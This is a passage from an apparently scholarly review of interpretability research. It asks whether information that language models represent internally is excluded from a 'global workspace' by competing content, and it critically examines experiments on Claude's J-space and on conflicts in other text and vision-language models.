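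The best place to look would be about halfway through the network, where the J-space part has already settled on one country in most sentences but the rest of the activation often still has a share near 0.5. The losing country may therefore persist outside the J-space for a few layers after the other has won inside it. This would resemble the unchosen meanings of "focus" in Baars's example. But a share near 0.5 could also mean that the activation represents neither country properly. Nobody has yet erased the winning country at that stage to see whether the other replaces it.

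### Words that drop out of a list

A more natural experiment tested how much the J-space can hold. Claude read lists of 80 words, and at each comma the researchers counted how many of the words were readable. A word was readable if it ranked among the lens's top 25 in at least one workspace layer.

When the words were unrelated, about six of the words Claude had already reached were readable at any comma, however long the list became. Only one or two were readable in a single layer. When all the words came from one category, nearly all 80 were readable after Claude had reached the first few, including words it had not yet reached. Claude was evidently representing the category, which made all its members readable, rather than storing each word separately.

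The most suggestive result came from lists that changed category every 20 words. Words from the current category stayed readable throughout its block, then dropped out within a few words of a new category starting. In one list of animals followed by colours, colour words dominated the readout after a single colour. The animals had stayed readable for as long as the list kept naming animals, so the arrival of colours must have displaced them, rather than the passage of time.

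This looks like one content displacing another, but the measure could exaggerate the effect because a word's rank depends on the scores of all the other words. If colour words rise to the top, animal words drop even when their own scores have not changed. The researchers got similar results with other cut-offs, but those were also based on rank. Tracking the animal words' scores as the category changes would show whether their encoding had weakened.

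Claude can also still attend to the dropped words at the positions where it first read them. The list experiment included no questions about the earlier words, so it does not show that Claude could no longer report them. Claude may not have needed them at the later commas.

The researchers did not use a separate probe to look for the dropped words either. Among other possibilities, the words may have left the activation altogether, survived outside the J-space, or stayed inside it at a lower rank. Only survival outside the J-space would fit a content that lost a competition, and even then one would have to show that the words came back into use when the researchers erased the new category.

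Dehaene and Naccache helped prompt an experiment that begins to address what happens to earlier words. In people, learning to link two events across a gap of a second or two seems to require awareness, while linking events that overlap does not. Jack Lindsey, who supervised the Anthropic study, suggested an equivalent test for Claude, using sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired completion when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

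Earlier words therefore seem to need the J-space to be useful after a gap, even though attention can reach them. This does not show that the words in between compete with the earlier ones. Testing that would require keeping the gap the same length while varying how much the words in between occupy the J-space.

The capacity of the J-space is also uncertain. Gurnee and colleagues used a different method, counting the J-lens vectors needed to describe an activation, and found about 25 in a typical case. Dehaene and Naccache note that this is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, but that many of the words are redundant. They suggest that the J-space may hold something closer to a single state of mind. Wang and Reid found fewer than five readable list words on average in three other models. Two contents would seldom have to compete if Claude's J-space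 can hold about 25, but almost any change of subject would produce a loser if it can hold only one coherent idea.

### Holding fruit in mind while doing a sum

To test whether contents interfere with each other, the researchers asked Claude to copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on two things. These were either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and an arithmetic problem, 3² − 2. The researchers used the lens to check which of the two was readable at each copied token.

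| What Claude had to keep in mind | When one was readable, how often the other was too | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and a sum | 9% | 29% |

The two concepts shared tokens about as often as expected by chance, which is hard to reconcile with a store that can only hold one thing at a time. But the concept and the answer to the sum rarely shared tokens. In one example, fruit was readable in the middle of the word "crookedly", and the answer, seven, at the word "on" shortly afterwards.

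The control somewhat complicates the comparison because its prompts gave Claude only one thing to think about. If having two tasks makes the answer readable at fewer tokens, the overlap will fall below the control even if the fruit does not exclude the answer at any token.

Overall, the sum's answer was readable less often when Claude also had to hold a concept in mind. It reached the lens's top five somewhere in the sentence on 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only task. Dehaene and Naccache describe this as a moderate drop in the model's performance and take it as a sign of limited capacity. But the percentages measure only how often the answer was readable. Claude never had to state the answer, so the experiment did not measure whether it could.

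These missing answers may be the best place in the study to look for a content that lost a competition. On most of those trials, the answer would presumably have been readable without the second task, and the concept in that task is an identifiable rival. But the researchers did not use a separate probe to check whether Claude had worked out the answer. If it had not, the concept interfered with the calculation, and there was no "seven" to keep out of the J-space. If a probe did find "seven" outside the J-space, the next step would be to erase the fruit concept and see whether the answer became readable and usable.

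Instructions can also keep a content out of the J-space when it has no obvious rival. Merely mentioning a concept in the prompt usually made it readable there while Claude copied the sentence. Telling Claude not to think about the concept made little difference, but telling it that the concept was irrelevant to the task made the concept readable much less often than a bare mention did. The concept was a candidate for entry, and the instruction apparently reduced its chances. This resembles what happens when people ignore shapes of the wrong colour, but again no one looked for the concept outside the J-space.

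### One gate or many

Even if Claude keeps contents out of the J-space, they may not all be competing for the same store. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long find strong evidence in the study for a set of privileged representations, but are not yet convinced that these form a unified stream. They do see signs of one in the limits on capacity and in the way one step of reasoning leads to another.

Their doubts concern the J-lens as much as the model. If the true workspace also holds contents that no single token expresses, counting J-lens vectors will not measure how full it is. The lens also selects directions for their influence on later words, and many parts of the network may respond strongly to those directions for largely unrelated reasons.

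The best evidence for a shared format is that one swap works across many tasks. Researchers gave Claude prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and made the same edit each time, replacing the model's internal representation of France with that of China. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the edit would have changed at most one answer if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

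That inference is too strong. The researchers made the swap at every position and across many layers, so if several copies used the same direction, the swap would have changed them all at once. The result shows that different circuits read the same code, but not that they depend on one copy or that one mechanism determines whether the country becomes available to all of them.

The shared code also worked much better for some contents than for others. Across sixteen kinds of question, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. It succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words at normal strength. The swap failed most often when the original content was only weakly readable. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space or encode them in a way the J-lens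 does not capture. An experimenter looking for a losing content would do better to start with countries, since a failed number swap is hard to interpret.

Nanda is persuaded that language models have a shared space for the intermediate steps of a computation, and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He is less sure of the study's detailed claims about that space, such as its capacity and the sudden transition, because he suspects that other explanations may fit some of the evidence and that some results may not carry over to other models.

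A larger gap is that nobody has explained how a content enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues say some form of selection seems to be at work, but they have not identified the mechanism. Butlin and colleagues think an explanation of how contents enter might even change the picture of a limited store. Without one, when a content is absent, it is hard to tell whether a rival content or something else kept it out.

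Content may go unreported because attention fails to carry it to where Claude needs it. The researchers identified the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that were best at copying J-space contents from one position to another. Disabling them cut the rate at which Claude reported planted thoughts from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce it. With the copying heads disabled, a concept could be in the J-space while Claude read the prompt and still go unreported, even though it had not lost to another concept.

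A result from outside the study is a closer example of content that is present but inaccessible. Gurnee and colleagues cite Bogdan and Lindsey's finding that a model encodes the name or traits of a person or thing in one format while it is under discussion and in another afterwards. The model can use only the first format to answer explicit questions about this information. Competition from the new subject could make the old one inaccessible, but the model might equally change the format whenever a subject ends, even if no new one follows.

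## Rejected alternatives and unspoken right answers in other models

In most of the experiments on Claude, it wasn't obvious what the unused content could have lost to. When a model answers wrongly, the wrong answer is a natural candidate. If a model calls a blue banana yellow even though "blue" can be decoded from its activations, an experimenter can try removing "yellow". The right answer may still have affected the output, since it could have come a close second and taken probability from the wrong one.

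### Right answers that later layers override

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task and then asked them to label one more. In some prompts every example was mislabelled in a consistent way, so all vegetables might be labelled "sport". Averaged over 14 tasks, GPT-J got 65.5% of labels right after correct examples and 37.4% after wrong ones.

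Under the logit lens, prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones gave similar accuracy up to about layer 13 and then diverged. With wrong examples, switching off every layer after the 16th raised accuracy to 47.7%. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers worked equally well (47.6%), while switching off only the other components did almost nothing (38.0%). Some late heads attended to the labels of similar examples and copied them. Removing five such heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by 38.9% on average.

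This comes close to the rival-removal test, because cutting off a route by which the wrong label reaches the answer partly restores the right label. The output format cannot be the problem, since the same format works much better after correct examples. But it is unclear whether the right label was still present in the late layers. Halawi and colleagues read it only through the logit lens, which favours the wrong label there. A separate probe might have shown whether the late layers had overwritten the right one. The prompt also may not have required the right label. After forty examples that call vegetables "sport", a model can continue the pattern and call a beet "sport" without the true category.

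*CoRect* (2026) used the logit lens on wrong answers to factual questions. In more than 56% of them, the right answer appeared in the middle layers before the model gave a different one. The right answer faded in the later layers in 154 cases and stayed dominant until the last layer in another 128. Those 128 are poor examples of exclusion from a workspace, because an answer that leads until the last layer has been available to nearly the whole network and must have lost at the output.

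### A remembered fact against a stated falsehood

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested models on prompts that contradicted a fact they had learned in training. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model could complete with "Apple" or "Google". GPT-2 Small ranked the falsehood above the fact 96% of the time, and the larger Pythia-6.9B did so about 70% of the time.

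The two heads in GPT-2 that most favoured the factual answer did so by attending to "Google" and lowering its score. McDougall and colleagues had already found that these heads suppress copying. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to "Google" by five, lowering its score further, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%.

The scores of both words grew through the layers, from below 1 to around 15, so the fact reached the output but scored lower than the falsehood. If "Apple" is already in second place, lowering the score of "Google" will put it first without changing the score of "Apple". Its move to first place therefore doesn't show that the falsehood had been blocking the fact.

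Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and added prompts that ended with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone. They also found that GPT-2 could not recall the fact for nearly half of the original 10,000 prompts, even without the falsehood, so in those cases there may have been no recalled fact competing with the falsehood. The table gives their GPT-2 results without those prompts. It also excludes prompts that the unaltered model completed with neither the fact nor the falsehood, so the last column starts at zero.

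| End of the prompt | Suppressing heads | Fact | Falsehood | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Unchanged | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Strengthened | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Strengthened | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

With the repeated sentence, the fact gained nearly all the answers that the falsehood lost, but with the question it gained only 593 while the falsehood lost 1,996. Perhaps the fact had already won wherever it was strong, and in the remaining prompts it was too weak to win even without the falsehood. Removing a competing answer can therefore show that the losing answer was too weak to win anyway.

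The format matters here too, since asking a question instead of repeating the sentence raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 50%, about as much as strengthening the heads did. Many prompts also contained the answer, because product names such as "Honda Aviator" include the company's name. The method was much less effective in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, where intervening on the most influential heads raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

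A model can also fail to use a stored fact when the prompt contains no competing answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and others on six language models. With an irrelevant passage in the prompt, the models failed over 60% of the time to use an answer they had learned in training. So when a false statement stops a model from giving a stored answer, experimenters should check whether an irrelevant statement of the same length has the same effect.

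These conflicts may not share one mechanism. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports evidence that heads that favour the prompt and heads that favour memory can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies contradictions within a model's own stored knowledge and tentatively suggests that separate circuits retrieve different answers, with the most strongly activated circuit determining the output. If so, the circuits would really be competing, but they would not need a workspace to do it.

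### Blue strawberries and blue bananas

Models that process both images and text allow a cleaner conflict, because an experimenter can recolour an object without changing anything else in the picture. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five such models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry was in the picture or what colour a strawberry usually is. The models generally did well on the first question but often answered "blue" to the second.

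The researchers then looked for attention heads that carried the difference between the two questions. They found a small set in each model and switched it off at the position where the model answers. They did this only for pictures on which the model had answered both questions correctly.

| Model | Right about the usual colour of a recoloured object | Answers that changed from usual to seen colour | Answers that changed from seen to usual colour |
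|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 17.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 55.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

This at first seems to be the best case of rival removal in the literature. When the experimenter disables the heads that support the model's answer "red", the model answers "blue" instead. The effect also appeared with other conflicts, such as a cube-shaped watermelon, but only 38% to 59% of the answers about what is usual changed in those cases.

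However, a model that works properly doesn't need the colour in the picture, "blue", to answer a question about the usual colour. "Blue" became the default once "red" was gone. The heads may also carry the instruction rather than the colour. In two of the three model families, many of them shift attention between the image and the text depending on the question. Without them, the model may treat "usually" as if it meant "here". Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their result may partly reflect how the models process the two questions.

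The trials they left out are more promising. When a model wrongly says that strawberries are usually blue, the correct answer is "red" and "blue" is its likely rival. One would first have to show that the model had recalled "red" in those trials. The models gave the usual colour over 90% of the time when shown normally coloured pictures, but they could have read that answer off the picture. A probe for the remembered colour would settle this, and the experimenter could then erase "blue" and see whether the model answered "red".

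Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied the opposite mistake, in which a model is shown a blue banana, is asked about the colour in the picture, and says yellow. Across ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, linear probes could identify the pictured colour almost perfectly by the middle layers. The probes' confidence differed by less than 0.03 between trials the model got right and wrong, so the colour was evidently present even when the model answered wrongly.

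The evidence that "blue" lost a competition with "yellow" is weaker. Models with a larger final gap between the scores of the two colours succeeded more often, but this is close to a definition of success, because the model answers with the highest-scoring word. The researchers also replaced the activations for a blue banana with those for a yellow one, which changed between 60% and 84% of answers from the seen colour to the usual one. This confirms that models use the seen colour when they answer correctly, but it does not show what happens to "blue" when they answer "yellow".

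Replacing the activation at the last position alone changed almost no answers, so at the layers tested the colour was still at the image positions. In some failures, attention may never have moved it to the last position, where the model answers, which would explain those failures without a rival.

One of their methods strengthened 50 features associated with the seen colour and weakened 50 associated with the usual one. InternVL2 had initially got about 48 of 293 answers wrong. The method corrected 14 of these, just under a third, and made 3 correct answers wrong. We would expect some improvement if the two colours competed, but also if the seen colour were merely represented too weakly. Separating the two explanations would require weakening the usual colour without changing the seen one.

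### Images that a model encodes but does not use

Models can also misread images when their stored knowledge does not suggest a different answer. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on six tasks that depend mainly on vision, such as deciding which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. The models often scored at chance, although their vision encoders (the parts that first process the image) held the necessary information. Probes at every layer did about as well as the encoder by itself, so the information was not lost after the encoder.

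Learning a better prompt helped somewhat, but training the language part of the model helped most. Fu and colleagues report that this training also did most to overcome the model's bias towards particular multiple-choice answers. The right answer could in principle have been losing to that bias. But training changes the network, so the improvement fits equally well with a language model that had never learned to read this kind of visual information. A failure to turn the information into a letter from A to D would also explain the results.

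The lack of a learned reader cannot fully explain every failure of this kind. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) used masks to highlight the parts of the image that deep layers attend to, which improved the accuracy of several model families without any training. Since the weights stayed the same, the models must already have been able to use at least some of the evidence in those parts. But highlighting some parts also makes the others less prominent, so the result does not show whether the evidence had been too weak or had been crowded out by something else in the image.

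A model may also leave an attribute unmentioned because nobody asked about it. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the J-lens to vision-language models. One version is applied to the vision encoder, and another to the language model that combines the encoded image with the question. Image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens, so the second version weights the two types equally when averaging their effects.

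In the encoder, Huang and Wang could read objects and attributes such as colour and material from small patches of the image. In the language model, what they could read depended on the question. This design is well suited to testing for competition because the encoder processes the image before the question comes in, so changing the question cannot change how strongly the encoder represents the colour or the object.

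So far, though, the evidence shows only that the model selects what it needs. If a question about a bicycle's colour makes "bicycle" less readable, the model may no longer need the object's name. The model could also still hold the name in an idle form that the lens misses. A question that requires both the object and the colour would rule out lack of need as the explanation.

Huang and Wang also found that changing concepts inside the model changed its answers to multi-step questions, and that the effect generally grew when they represented each concept by several words instead of one. If editing a single word's direction has no effect in such a test, the edit may have been incomplete. In their training results, concepts became readable early, but the question did not reliably select among them until later. A model that is early in training might therefore fail to select a content because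 it has not yet learned how to select.

### A causal answer that depends on the format

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked language models questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as an imaginary world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such items, a linear probe recovered the answer that the premises supported with at least 96.9% accuracy in every model, but the models' own "Yes" or "No" was right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, did no better than much smaller ones.

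The commonsense answer looks like a rival, and one might conclude that it kept the right answer out. But when Ding and Zhang changed only how the model had to respond, the gap almost disappeared. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5:

| How the model had to answer | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Yes or no to whether one thing caused the other | 26.3% |
| Completing a linking statement | 58.8% |
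| Choosing the direction of an arrow | 71.3% |
| Choosing between two directions labelled A and B | 98.8% |

If the model can report a content almost perfectly by choosing a letter, that content is not generally inaccessible. Competition is still possible, because the A/B question may weaken the influence of common sense. But the competition would have to be specific to one way of answering, and a failure of the output format is the simpler explanation.

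Ding and Zhang compared pairs of prompts that asked about cause and effect in opposite orders and measured how much the model's predictions differed. Erasing the direction in the model's activations that encodes the answer cut the difference by 96.3%, while erasing a random direction left it almost unchanged. This suggests that the model uses the direction, but the premises in these pairs agreed with common sense, so the result does not show whether the model also uses it when the two conflict. Pushing activations along the same direction changed the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no answers by at most 2.5 percentage points.

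Copying a whole activation worked better. For 42 items that the model had got wrong, the researchers replaced the activation at the last position with one from a matching commonsense item, which corrected 57.1% of them. But they did this at layer 27 of a 28-layer network, where the activation already largely determines the next word. The patch may therefore have supplied an answer from the other prompt rather than bringing out one that the model already contained.

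It is also somewhat unclear what the probe detects. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their original labels partly overlapped with the form of the question. They built stricter items that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On these items, the probe and the stated answers of a 14-billion-parameter model were both perfect, which left no gap between them to explain.

A similar conflict appears in the much smaller model used in *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026), a transformer with 25.7 million parameters. It predicts numerically what will happen if someone changes a variable, so the problem of verbal format does not arise. In some test cases, the observed correlation and the true causal effect have opposite signs. The model follows the correlation, although earlier work had decoded the causal structure from its activations. The correlation is therefore a plausible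 rival to the causal structure.

Xun replaced the activations at the positions that hold the observed data with activations from a counterpart in which the model did not follow the correlation. On average, this produced 89% of the change in the answers that blanking out the data produced, so the data had been driving the answers. But this does not show that the causal structure took over, because the measure compares the replacement with blanking out the data, not with the correct causal answer. Only 48 of 608 cases were suitable for the test.

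A more targeted intervention, adding a single direction to the activations, did worse. It reduced the model's constant pull towards the correlation from 0.382 to 0.264, but Xun had set a target of 0.08 in advance. The causal structure may not be encoded in a single direction, or the model may be unable to use it even when the correlation is weaker.

### Reporting an altered sentence

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a model nine numbered sentences, added the same vector to its activations at every token of one sentence, and asked it which sentence they had altered. They also trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the activation at the point where the model answers. Chance accuracy was 11.1%. They used OLMo 3, whose developers have published copies from many stages of training.

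Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Nothing in the early result suggests that the information lost to a competing signal, though in the debate about whether models can introspect, it would look like information that exists but cannot reach the output. Even before any training, when the network had learned neither to use the information nor to answer questions, a probe could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time.

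The probe also had an advantage, since it learned from 288 labelled trials and the model saw none. A young model might fail any question about numbered sentences. One could check this by asking it which sentence mentions a dog. If it failed there too, the problem would be the task or the output format, not access to the alteration.

Format does not explain every failure. The finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues altered the activations at layer 6 instead of layer 0, even though the question was the same and the prompt had no new content. The alteration may have come too late for some of the layers that would normally have passed it on. The researchers did not test whether the model relies on the features their probe reads, so the study shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

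### The currency riddle

The rejected alternative is sometimes the wrong answer. Wang and Reid asked three models which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. To answer, a model has to identify Italy and then recall the lira. "Euro" is an easy mistake because euro notes and coins replaced the lira in 2002.

Wang and Reid counted how often each word was readable with the J-lens across all layers and positions. A word filled a "slot" if its vector was among the first 25 that their method chose to reconstruct an activation and its weight exceeded 5% of the activation's length. Ouro, which passes its input through the same 48 layers four times, gave the correct answer, the Italian lira. "Euro" peaked at 259 slots in the second pass and then fell to 188, while "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the four passes. The same shift appeared under all twelve combinations of settings they tried.

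"Euro" still filled 188 slots at the end, so it had hardly left the J-space, although the change in counts looks like one idea pushing out another. It is also unclear whether "Italy" was its rival, because "Italy" is a step towards the answer, and "lira" is the word that competes with "euro" to be the answer. The two counts could also change for separate reasons, one as the model works out the country and the other as support for the euro weakens.

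One could test for competition by erasing "Italy" and checking whether Ouro answers "euro". The erasure would have to be repeated on every remaining pass, because Ouro tends to rebuild its contents each time. If Ouro then answered "euro", the experimenter would still need to determine whether "Italy" had been suppressing that answer or whether the model just guesses "euro" when it cannot identify the country.

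Huginn, which repeats a smaller block of layers, gave the wrong answer, the euro. "Italy" and related words filled only 5 slots in the whole network, but this doesn't show that "euro" kept "Italy" out. Huginn may never have identified the country, and Wang and Reid found that it was generally poor at questions that require an intermediate step. The lens could also have missed an unused representation of Italy, so a separate probe would be needed to show that Huginn hadn't identified the country.

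Results from the third model, Qwen3.6-27B, hint that unspoken alternatives weaken near the output. On a question about sport, words for sports that the model did not mention filled 123 slots in the middle layers and none in the last eight layers, where the words it wrote still filled 116. But the method still selected some of the unspoken words with weights below the minimum for counting, so they may have faded instead of disappearing.

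### How the cases compare

The table applies the three claims to each content that supposedly lost a competition. "Assumed" means the claim would have to be true for the content to have lost, but the experiment did not establish it.

| Supposed loser | Present | Inert | Defeated by a rival | Would a format failure explain it as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label after wrong examples | Shown in middle layers | Assumed | Partly shown, if the prompt needs the label | No |
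| Remembered fact after a falsehood | Shown for many prompts | No, it still scores highly | Shown at the output only | Partly |
| Seen colour, when asked for the usual one | Shown by its return | Assumed | No, probably unneeded | No |
| Seen colour of a blue banana | Shown | Assumed | Assumed | No |
| Visual information in the six tasks | Shown | Assumed | Assumed | Yes |
| Attribute the question does not ask for | Shown in the encoder | Assumed | No, probably unneeded | No |
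| Causal answer that contradicts common sense | Shown, with doubts about the probe | Doubtful | Assumed | Yes, and better |
| Causal effect that contradicts a correlation | Shown in earlier work | Assumed | Partly shown | No |
| Altered sentence, early in training | Shown | Assumed | No rival identified | Yes |
| "Euro" in Ouro | Shown by the lens | Assumed | Assumed | No |
| "Italy" in Huginn | Barely detected | Assumed | Assumed | No |
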